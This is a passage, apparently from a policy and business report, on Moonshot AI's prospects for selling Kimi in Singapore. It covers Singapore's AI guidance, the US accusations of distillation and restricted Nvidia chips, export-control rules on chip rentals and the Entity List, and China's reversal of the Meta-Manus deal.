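| Alibaba | Cloud services, including its Qwen models | International cloud headquarters, data centres and a contracting company |
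| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Systems for governments and businesses, and an API | A contracting company and an advertised sales job |
| MiniMax | Consumer apps, video generation and an API | A company that operates its video service |
| DeepSeek | Free weights and a very cheap API | Unclear |
| Moonshot | API, subscriptions and other companies' cloud platforms | A contracting company and an advertised sales job |

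Alibaba has the strongest position in Singapore. Its cloud business set up its international headquarters there in 2015. In July 2025 it announced an AI centre in the city to support more than 5,000 businesses and 100,000 developers worldwide. It can sell a customer storage, computing and Qwen in the same contract. But Asia Tech Review's *China’s AI firms are levelling up their strategies* cites a New York Times report that Alibaba was struggling to turn its models' popularity into revenue.

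Z.ai, still often called Zhipu, has concentrated on governments and large organizations that want to control their own AI systems. 李 mentions a national AI platform in Malaysia. Systems installed on customers' premises brought in 74% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan (about $100 million), but in the first half of 2026 most of its revenue came from its API and model platform. If the categories are similar, Z.ai has moved quickly into Moonshot's main business. In June 2025 OpenAI, which competes with both companies, listed Singapore and Malaysia among the places where Z.ai had offices.

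MiniMax earned two-thirds of its $79 million revenue in 2025 from its own AI products, such as Talkie, an app for chatting with fictional characters. It offers its video generator, Hailuo, through a Singapore company called Nanonoble. A consumer business like this needs few local salespeople. DeepSeek needs even fewer, because developers come to it for its free weights and low prices. 李 considers DeepSeek's approach influential but not very good at making money.

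李 describes Moonshot's approach as "搭船出海", or going to sea on someone else's ship. The ship is mainly Amazon. Moonshot rents some of its computing capacity from Amazon's cloud business and sells Kimi through it, and the two companies develop products together for finance, healthcare and manufacturing. Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, said Moonshot also valued Amazon's reputation and its ability to meet legal requirements around the world.

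Amazon offers Kimi in two ways. On AWS Marketplace, an online shop for business software, the customer pays through Amazon but sends its requests to Moonshot's own service. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the model on its own computers. A Singapore bank that wants to keep its data from Moonshot should therefore choose Bedrock and check which country its requests go to.

When Moonshot sells through Amazon, it gives up a share of revenue and risks losing its direct relationships with customers. A journalist asked Huang whether Moonshot was handing over those relationships and becoming a mere pipe. Huang replied only that working with Amazon was a very good choice for some customers. 李 thinks the risk is manageable because Moonshot also sells through Google, Microsoft and smaller platforms. An employee in Singapore could reduce the risk further by getting to know customers directly, and could also persuade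 the cloud companies' large regional sales teams to recommend Kimi. That would fit Moonshot's existing approach better than building its own sales force.

### Local use of Chinese models

Singapore's best-known AI project uses a Chinese model. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of free language models for Southeast Asia. In November 2025 it released a version made by taking a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and training it further on text in languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. This costs much less than training a model from scratch, because Qwen had already learned grammar, facts and reasoning from a huge amount of text.

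Some news reports overstated the change by describing it as Singapore replacing American models with a Chinese one. AI Singapore had based earlier versions of SEA-LION on models from Meta and Google, and Marketing-Interactive reports that Google's work with the programme also led to a SEA-LION v4 built on a Google model. The programme seems to use whichever open models suit its purposes.

Kimi would be harder to use in the same way. K3 has nearly 90 times as many parameters as that Qwen model, so training it further would need far more computing power. A small company can run a compressed version of the Qwen-based model on a good laptop but would need an expensive server to run K3. Moonshot would gain prestige from a regional version of Kimi, but few of the intended users could run it themselves.

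The bank OCBC is the clearest commercial example. In 2025, it told The Wall Street Journal that it had built about 30 internal tools with open models, using Google's Gemma to summarize documents, Qwen to help write software and DeepSeek to analyse market trends. This is encouraging for Moonshot because it shows that a large Singapore bank will use Chinese models for some work. But a developer may earn nothing if the bank runs the models itself.

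It is unclear whether any Singapore bank, telecom company or government agency uses Kimi. Some may use it without saying so, particularly through a cloud platform. A named local customer would help Moonshot a great deal, because cautious buyers often first ask who else in their industry uses the product.

Buyers have several reasons to be cautious. A bank or hospital may worry about data protection law and the Chinese government's possible access to its data. Any company that needs a reliable service would worry about Kimi's shortages of computing capacity in 2026, and a business with American customers may fear new US restrictions. Chinese models also tend to avoid or slant answers about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, which hardly matters for checking invoices but could embarrass a newspaper or university.

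American suppliers carry political risks too. In June 2026, Ang reported that the US government had barred people outside the United States from using Anthropic's Mythos model. Even a temporary restriction gives a Singapore company a reason to keep an open model in reserve, since nobody else can switch off a copy on the company's own computers. The company could choose Qwen or DeepSeek instead of Kimi.

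### The government's position

Singapore's leaders have repeatedly welcomed technology from both the United States and China. In Beijing on 21 November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the country wanted to be "a place that is open" and to "use the best technology available for Singapore's own needs" (Tian, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). He also offered foreign companies a platform for expanding into Southeast Asia. He gave the example of driverless cars. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide already run trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028.

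Wong accepted that some division might be inevitable in sensitive, advanced technology, but did not say whether that included models like Kimi. Low (2026) reported in *Singapore can ‘make a good living’ in a multipolar world* that, on the same trip, Wong said Singapore wanted to "be able to do business with both sides", but that companies' abuse of its position as a trusted hub was a real concern. He was responding to a journalist's question about a case involving Nvidia chips.

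In February 2026, Minister Josephine Teo said Singapore had to remain a "trusted node" with which other countries could share their most sophisticated technology without fear of misuse (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI*). She described the government as "consistent in being pro-Singapore", whichever country its choices suited. This position gives Chinese companies room to operate, but only as long as their presence does not endanger Singapore's access to American technology.

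She gave 5G mobile networks as an example of a choice the government leaves to companies. The government never banned the Chinese supplier Huawei, but in 2020 Singtel chose Ericsson for its main 5G network, and StarHub and M1 chose Nokia, leaving Huawei with a smaller role. Moonshot could similarly face no objection from the government but get few orders from large customers.

The government has also been selective about its own use of Chinese models. In July 2025, Teo called innovations such as DeepSeek "very welcome" because they lowered costs, but said Singapore was not using it in its AI development plans. Chan Chun Sing, while education minister, had earlier challenged the Singapore University of Technology and Design to have American and Chinese models "working side by side", according to Asia News Network's *Singapore aims to be a trusted, neutral hub for collaboration*. Neither remark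 commits a government agency to buying a Chinese model.

Singapore was also cautious about joining China's diplomatic efforts on AI. In September 2026 it was still considering an invitation to take part in China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

### Guidance that buyers will follow

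Singapore has no general AI law requiring Moonshot to get a licence before selling Kimi. Moonshot's customers have to manage the risks, and they will expect the company to help.

The strictest expectations apply to finance. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and the parts on controls throughout a system's life take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A bank that signed a two-year contract with Moonshot in January 2027 would have to meet both sets before the contract ended. Breaking the authority's guidelines is not in itself an offence, but the authority can count it against a bank when assessing the bank's risk management.

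Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, which discusses the draft version, notes that a financial institution remains responsible for risks from AI systems it gets from outside suppliers. A bank that used Kimi to help decide which loan applications need a closer look would want to know how often the model makes mistakes, whether it treats similar applicants differently and when Moonshot plans to change it. Moonshot's salesperson would need engineers in Beijing to answer many of these questions.

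Open weights could help here because a bank that runs its own copy of Kimi can keep one version for years and test it as thoroughly as it likes. The supplier of a closed model may withdraw an old version on a few months' notice. But a bank running its own copy would have to do more of the testing and maintenance itself.

IMDA published voluntary guidance on AI agents in January 2026 and updated it in May. The new version covers agents from outside suppliers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Under the guidance, organizations should limit an agent's powers from the start, make particular people accountable for it, add technical controls and tell users how to use it responsibly. For example, an online shop might let a Kimi agent refund up to S$50, require an employee's approval for anything larger, and keep a record of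 every refund. IMDA is also developing guidelines for testing agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

A Chinese supplier may be able to reuse some of the paperwork it prepares at home. IMDA and a Chinese state research institute have compared their AI governance frameworks and identified where the requirements correspond, and Singapore has done the same with an American framework. Tian reports that the comparison with China could save businesses in both markets from duplicating work. The comparison does not mean that either country accepts the other's approvals, so Moonshot would still have to show a Singapore customer that Kimi meets local expectations.

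## American accusations and how US rules reach a Singapore subsidiary

Singapore's rules leave Moonshot fairly free to sell Kimi there. American rules matter more because Moonshot relies on chips from the American company Nvidia and sells partly through American cloud platforms.

On 22 July 2026, six days after the launch of Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made two separate accusations against Moonshot in a post on X. He said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3, and that it had obtained Nvidia chips that the US bars Chinese companies from buying. By early December there was no sign that the government had published its evidence for either claim.

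### The distillation claim

According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the classic version, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word, such as 90% for one word and 8% for another. The student learns more from these probabilities than from the right answer alone, because they also show which wrong answers were nearly right.

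A customer of a closed model like Fable normally gets only the finished text. To distill it, a developer would therefore have to collect many answers and train the student model to produce similar ones. For example, the developer could have the teacher repair 100,000 faulty programs, save each repair with the steps that led to it, and train the student to take similar steps. This is much cheaper than paying programmers to write the examples.

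AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and Thinking Machines did something similar with Kimi K2.5. Kratsios accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, but he objected to companies covertly distilling closed American models on a large scale.

Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, as Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Such evidence could exist in Anthropic's records, which might link many requests to Moonshot, and in Moonshot's training data, which would show whether K3 was trained on the answers. Outsiders can examine only how K3 behaves, which proves little. A model can sound like Claude simply because the web now contains so much text Claude wrote.

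In February 2026, before Fable 5 existed, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of collecting more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to improve its own models. It accused DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing the same. The earlier accusation makes the new claim more plausible, but it concerned earlier versions of Claude. It is unclear whether Anthropic supplied the information about Fable that Kratsios referred to.

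Several AI experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds the copyright in an AI model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). This is a good objection to Kratsios's word "stealing" and to the phrase "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property", used by Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state. But it doesn't answer the complaint that Moonshot broke a contract. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude's answers to build a competing model, and Anthropic does not offer its frontier models to Chinese companies.

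Some researchers also pointed to K3's technical innovations, such as its method of handling long texts. These are evidence that Moonshot's engineers did original work, but the company could still have trained K3 partly on answers from another company's model.

### What fits into 37 days

The Moonshot reply that Shen reported was a post on X by an employee, Randy Xian, not a company statement. Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and K3 appeared 37 days later, on 16 July. Xian may have meant a later stage of Fable's release.

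That is very little time for pretraining, the long first stage of training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. Suppose Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as K2. Pretraining would take about 19 trillion trillion operations, or 27 days on 20,000 Nvidia H200 chips running at 40% of their top speed. Moonshot would then have had ten days to do the rest of the training, test the model and prepare to serve customers. Pretraining was much more likely finished, or nearly finished, before Fable 5 came out.

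The later stages are much faster. If each of those 100,000 program repairs were 10,000 tokens long, they would total a billion tokens, one thirty-thousandth of the text in the pretraining example. A large cluster could train on them within a day, even with several passes through the examples and plenty of wasted time. Collecting and checking the answers would probably take longer than the training.

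Moonshot could also have used Fable during reinforcement learning, either to score K3's attempts or to supply worked solutions to the tasks K3 kept failing. This stage can last for weeks, and a developer can change how it grades the model's attempts partway through.

The timing therefore rules out Fable as the source of most of K3's knowledge, but Fable could still have influenced how K3 writes code or works through a long task. Xian's joke is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot copied a whole model in a few weeks, but Kratsios's wording was looser. He also accused Moonshot of distilling "U.S. models" in general, and the launch date of Fable 5 has no bearing on whether Moonshot distilled older ones.

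### The chips in Thailand

Kratsios's second claim has two parts with different legal consequences. According to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026), he wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. The GB300 is part of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest chip generation. A Chinese company that acquired such servers without a licence would have taken part in a breach of US export rules. Renting time on someone else's servers in Thailand was generally considered legal in July.

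Reporters have learned more about the chips than about distillation, though their sources disagree. Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, which found that Moonshot had trained K3 on a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba. Several people close to Moonshot said the chips were H200s, an older type that the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell to China in limited numbers. Alibaba confirmed renting some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot but denied that the chips were H200s.

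Alibaba's denial makes it less clear whether the chips were Blackwells or older ones that Alibaba had bought lawfully. Another person, who knew about Moonshot's purchasing, told Bloomberg that Moonshot had a way to access Blackwell chips. This supports part of what Kratsios said, but the person didn't say whether Moonshot was buying or renting them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House about the remedy. According to Stan, he argued that the US should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. That position suits Nvidia's interest in selling chips, and it isn't evidence of whether Moonshot had GB300s.

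Moonshot quite plausibly rented Blackwell chips somewhere in Southeast Asia, since other Chinese companies did so openly. The claim that it acquired GB300 servers is more serious and has less public support. Restricted chips reach China in large numbers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smuggled or diverted chips in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole for Nvidia chips* (2026). But this estimate covers the whole country and is not evidence about Moonshot in particular.

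### Buying chips through a Singapore company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most US export controls. Its rules can apply to a sale between two foreign companies if the product is American or depends on American technology. Advanced Nvidia chips meet that test even though a Taiwanese factory makes them.

A supplier needs a licence to send such chips to any company that has its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is located. The bureau describes this as an existing requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that brought in new controls on 19 November. A Dell distributor in Singapore would need a licence to deliver a server with eight B300 chips to Novascent, just as it would for a delivery to Beijing.

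Moonshot's holding companies in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands are unlikely to change this. The rule depends on where the parent has its headquarters, and Moonshot would struggle to argue that the Cayman holding company of a business run from Beijing is headquartered in the Cayman Islands. The Hong Kong company would not help either, because US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. The new rule also directs chip exporters and data centres to check whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A supplier that checked properly would find that Moonshot is behind Novascent.

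Since 19 November, suppliers have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to almost anyone in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers file reports. Amazon can therefore keep adding chips to its Singapore data centres fairly easily, but a local telephone company that wanted to host Kimi would have to wait for a licence.

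### Renting chips

Until November, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The chips stayed in Thailand or Malaysia, and only data crossed the border. The US Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

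The new rule controls how the chips are used, but it still does not treat every cloud service as an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use its chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies or their subsidiaries. The requirement can also apply later, for example if a data centre bought its chips for a bank and then rents them to a Chinese AI company. The bureau will consider each application on its merits. It has exempted recommendation systems used by online shops and social networks.

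The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 has a score of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s, or a few hundred Blackwells. The 20,000-chip cluster that Moonshot reportedly used for K3 would be about 26 times the limit if the chips were H200s.

Running the finished model takes much less computing power. K3's recommended minimum of 64 chips would use about a twelfth of the limit if they were H200s. Novascent could therefore rent enough chips to serve quite a few business customers from Singapore without the data centre needing a licence. It might have to share the limit with the data centre's other Chinese customers, because the limit seems to cover all of them together. Data centres that are networked to work as one count as one, according to Morrison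 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Splitting a large order between two connected buildings would therefore not avoid the limit.

Data centres that already provided more than the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. If they do neither, they risk losing access to future chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule appeared. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and use foreign data centres mainly to run their models. If Moonshot does that, it could keep serving customers in Southeast Asia, but its next model would depend on the chips it can get in China.

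The rule could still change. The public can comment until 19 January, and Nvidia and the cloud companies have strong reasons to object. The bureau may also lack the authority to control cloud computing, since Congress gave it powers over goods, software and technology. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the bureau that authority. The Senate would also have to pass the bill before the bureau could rely on it.

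Morrison Foerster says the bureau made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. If the government acts on these assertions, it could argue that Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand was part of a breach even before November. The bureau's own statements of 2009 and 2014 would give Moonshot and the data centre's owner a fairly strong defence.

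### What the Entity List forbids

The controls described so far apply to Moonshot because it is Chinese, whereas the Entity List applies to companies by name. Once the Commerce Department lists a company, anyone sending it goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence. For some companies, the requirement applies only to certain products. Under the strictest listings, it applies to everything those rules cover, even an ordinary American laptop, and officials must presume that they should refuse the licence.

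The Commerce Department gave seven Southeast Asian companies, including Singapore's Megaspeed, listings of this strict kind in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not say that any of them had done so. The government can therefore list a company without proving a past offence, and it could list Moonshot without first settling the argument about Fable.

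An Entity List entry restricts what others may supply to the listed company but leaves them free to buy from it. A Singapore insurer could still pay for Kimi, because a payment to Moonshot is not in itself an export. An American company could still download the weights, because they would be going from Moonshot to the American company.

A Chinese AI developer can stay in business after the US puts it on the Entity List. Z.ai was added in January 2025 and has since sold shares in Hong Kong and expanded its API business, and Coinbase was using its models in June 2026. The comparison with Moonshot is imperfect because Z.ai had a large business installing systems for Chinese customers, while Moonshot earns more abroad and depends more on American cloud platforms.

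Those platforms could be Moonshot's main problem. When an American host prepares to launch a new Kimi model, it may want to send Moonshot unpublished software or technical advice on making the model run faster. If Moonshot were listed, the host would need a licence to do so. Many companies would also stop dealing with Moonshot, because a contract with a listed company means more legal work and awkward questions from Congress.

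Sanctions by the US Treasury would do much more damage. The Treasury can freeze a company's assets in the US and forbid Americans to do business with it. Amazon would have to stop paying Moonshot, and Singapore banks would probably close Novascent's accounts to protect their own access to dollars. According to SiliconANGLE, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said shortly before Kratsios's post that the US could sanction Chinese developers if proof emerged that they had copied American models.

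### The suspended affiliates rule

Adding Moonshot's Beijing company to the Entity List would not automatically restrict Novascent, because the list normally applies only to the legal entities named on it. The Commerce Department tried to change this in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which extends a listing to any company at least half owned by listed companies. In November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

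The affiliates rule was still not in force in early December 2026. Its suspension was due to end on 9 November, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. In response, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations for two months from 10 November, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also links the American extension to the truce. Whether the rule returns in January will probably depend on the state of US-China talks and have little to do with Moonshot.

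Even if the rule returned, its effect on Novascent would depend on which company the US listed. If the Hong Kong company owns Novascent and the US listed only Beijing Moonshot Technology, Novascent would be more like a sister company of the Beijing firm than its subsidiary, and the affiliates rule might not cover it. If the US also listed the Hong Kong or Cayman company, the rule would cover Novascent. The Treasury already applies a similar 50% rule to its own sanctions, so the truce does not protect Novascent from those.

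### What Novascent can sell, buy and rent

The table shows how these rules would apply to Novascent. The last column also shows what would happen if the affiliates rule took effect again and the US listed a company that owned at least half of Novascent.

| Activity | Early December 2026 | If the US listed only the Beijing company | If the US also listed Novascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling Kimi to a Singapore business | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, though some customers might leave |
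| Buying advanced Nvidia chips | The supplier needs a licence | The supplier needs a licence and would find it harder to get | The supplier needs a licence and would probably not get one |
| Renting 64 such chips | Generally allowed | Probably allowed, but some data centres would refuse | Uncertain, and most data centres would probably refuse |
| Renting several thousand | The data centre's chips need a licence | The same, with approval less likely | The same, with approval very unlikely |
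| Buying ordinary American laptops | Usually allowed | Allowed for Novascent's own use, but not to pass on to Beijing | The supplier needs a licence and would probably not get one |

An enterprise salesperson could therefore do nearly all of the advertised job under the rules of December 2026, and most of it after a listing. Signing up a customer for the API doesn't involve exporting anything American to Novascent. But Moonshot needs enough chips somewhere to answer the customer's requests, and the November rule makes that harder to promise.

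It is less obvious whether the rule applies to Kimi on Amazon's Bedrock. The rule covers computing that a data centre provides "to or for" a Chinese company. When a Singapore bank uses Kimi on Bedrock, Amazon provides the computing to the bank. Amazon would probably argue that it is not also providing it "for" Moonshot, even if Moonshot receives a share of the payment. That seems the more natural reading, but lawyers at the cloud companies may want the bureau to confirm it.

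Even the possibility of a listing hurts Moonshot. A bank that expects to use a supplier for five years will ask what happens if the US acts in the second year. Moonshot could point out that the bank would be free to keep using the weights it had already downloaded, but it can't promise continued access to a service that runs on rented Nvidia chips.

### What Washington had done by December

By early December, more than four months after Kratsios's post, the US had tightened rules for Chinese AI companies in general. There was no public sign that it had sanctioned Moonshot or put Moonshot or Novascent on the Entity List.

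The US government had not acted with much coordination. Kratsios did not clear his post with the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Stanciuc. A few days later, the department's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese companies reached Nvidia chips abroad. They drew up one list of countries with black markets in smuggled chips and another of countries where Chinese companies rented chips, which was still legal. The department had earlier shelved its draft rule on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

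The November rule went further than that draft. The Commerce Department said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), for *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen such a thing before. With several parts of the government pursuing different aims, Moonshot's customers will find it hard to predict what it will do next.

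The US had also restricted some government use of Chinese models. A defence law passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. In the summer of 2026, American officials were discussing the risks of cheaper Chinese models more widely, and Asia Tech Review mentions arguments for banning systems based on DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. A ban on government use could affect a Singapore engineering company that supplies the US Navy and has to show which software it uses, but it would not directly affect a Singapore retailer.

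### Chip enforcement in Singapore

Singapore does not consider itself obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it expects companies there to take them into account and prosecutes people who lie to get around them. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use a set of servers. The servers were worth about US$390 million, may have contained Nvidia chips, and went from Singapore to Malaysia. The charges rested on Singapore's law against deception, so prosecutors did not need to enforce American export controls.

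This approach would give Novascent little trouble if it were honest with its suppliers. If it rented chips from a Singapore data centre under its own name and disclosed its owner, the data centre might have to deal with the US government, but Novascent would have deceived nobody. If it ordered servers for a supposed Singapore office and shipped them to Beijing, it could face a fraud case in Singapore as well as American penalties.

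American officials began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had passed restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that they inspected the company with Singaporean officials in 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Both countries were still investigating when the US added the company to its export blacklist in November 2026, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Singapore was therefore cooperating with the US, but more than a year after the inspection it had not announced a conclusion.

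Another listed company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, Moonshot's main supplier. Alibaba said that Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips and that it would fight the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is not known whether any of Moonshot's computing capacity came through Apex. If some did, the listing could make it harder for Alibaba to replace or add chips there, even though Moonshot is not on the list.

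Singapore now has more reason to be strict. In the November rule, the bureau threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system. Singapore's banks, data centres and chip factories depend on American technology, so such penalties would hurt it far more than losing Moonshot's business. The government could welcome Moonshot's salesperson and still look closely at any large server order from Novascent.

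## Chinese controls and the planned stock market listing

Moonshot can employ a salesperson in Singapore without special permission from the Chinese government, but it may need permission to send money, technology or Chinese users' data there, and it needs clearance to sell shares in Hong Kong. Companies have taken these rules more seriously since April 2026, when China ordered the American company Meta to give up Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

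### What needs approval

| What Moonshot might do | What Chinese rules require |
|---|---|
| Hire a salesperson through Novascent | No special approval |
| Put money from the Beijing company into Novascent | Registration of the investment, or full approval if it is sensitive |
| Give Novascent source code or training methods | An export licence, if the technology is on a restricted list |
| Copy Chinese users' data to Singapore | A standard contract, certification or security assessment, depending on the data |
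| Sell control of the company to a foreign buyer | A national security review |
| List shares in Hong Kong | Clearance from the securities regulator |

The commerce ministry's list of restricted technologies has included some AI techniques since 2020, such as speech synthesis and personalized recommendations. A transfer within a corporate group can count as an export, so the Beijing company might need a licence to give Novascent its code for training Kimi. Ordinary API sales are much less of a problem because customers receive only the model's answers. Open weights are harder to classify, but there is no public sign that the ministry has objected to Moonshot publishing them. The ministry is more likely to restrict Moonshot's unpublished training methods.

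Under rules from 2018, a mainland company that invests in a foreign subsidiary must usually register the investment with the commerce ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. Novascent could avoid this requirement by paying a salesperson with revenue from Kimi's foreign users.

The data rules have an exemption that is useful for Kimi. Since March 2024, a company has not needed these approvals to send out data that it collected abroad and processed in China, as long as it adds no Chinese personal data or data the state considers important. A salesperson could probably also receive a list of a few thousand Chinese business contacts, but Moonshot could not copy its Chinese user records to Singapore without approval.

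The national security review covers foreign investors who gain control of Chinese businesses in sensitive fields, including key technologies and important internet services. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that an investor can have control with less than half the shares if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the third stage. They can also order the parties to reverse a deal.

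### How China reversed the Manus deal

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for users. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It released the agent in March 2025, then moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore that summer and laid off staff in China. By the end of the year, Manus had annualized revenue of $100 million, growing by 20% a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

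Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities began looking into the deal in January, and in March they barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April, the NDRC announced in a single sentence that it was blocking the foreign purchase of "the Manus project" and that the companies involved had to reverse the transaction, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the statement did not name Meta.

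The NDRC gave no reasons. Lawyers inferred the legal basis from the office that issued the decision, which handles security reviews under China's 2021 measures on foreign investment. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm O'Melveny, says this was the first time China had used those measures to reverse a completed deal. According to the firm, other laws would have worked less well. Export and data rules can stop a transfer of technology or information but don't let officials undo a change of ownership. A competition case would have taken longer and required the regulator to publish its reasons.

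Meta maintained that its purchase of Manus had "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). But it began to comply with China's order to reverse the deal, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. Later that month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that early investors, including HongShan, ZhenFund and Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

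Some users lost data because of the split. On 11 August, Manus announced that it would delete data that "certain users" had generated since 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. It cited regulatory requirements without specifying them, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). A business that lets an agent store its work should therefore keep its own copies, since a dispute over the agent's ownership can cut off access.

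By early September Manus was operating independently again under its founders. Its ownership was still unsettled, and Tencent might become its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

### What the decision meant for other companies

Officials said little about how they would treat similar cases, but the NDRC said in April that it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely, especially American investment. A commentary from the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) called the review uncommon but highly significant.

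Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, argues that Chinese regulators look at substance over form. If a company developed its technology in China with Chinese engineers and data, moving its headquarters to Singapore won't put a later sale out of their reach. The law firm O'Melveny similarly reads "project" in the NDRC's notice as referring to the business rather than a particular legal entity.

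Zhou also suggests that China acted because of the loss of important technology, data and engineers to an American competitor, and an apparent attempt to avoid Chinese rules by moving. This is plausible, but the NDRC has not confirmed any of it. One decision also can't show which deals the authorities would allow. They might have accepted a smaller foreign stake, or a buyer from another country.

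### Manus and Moonshot compared

| | Manus | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Moved from China to Singapore in 2025 | Beijing |
| Staff | Moved its core team and laid off staff in China | Based mainly in China, with one known vacancy in Singapore |
| Investors | HongShan, ZhenFund, Tencent and others, then Meta | Mostly Chinese, including HongShan, ZhenFund, Tencent and state-owned companies |
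| Foreign buyer | Meta | None known |
| Models | Built its agent mainly on other companies' models | Develops its own and publishes the weights |

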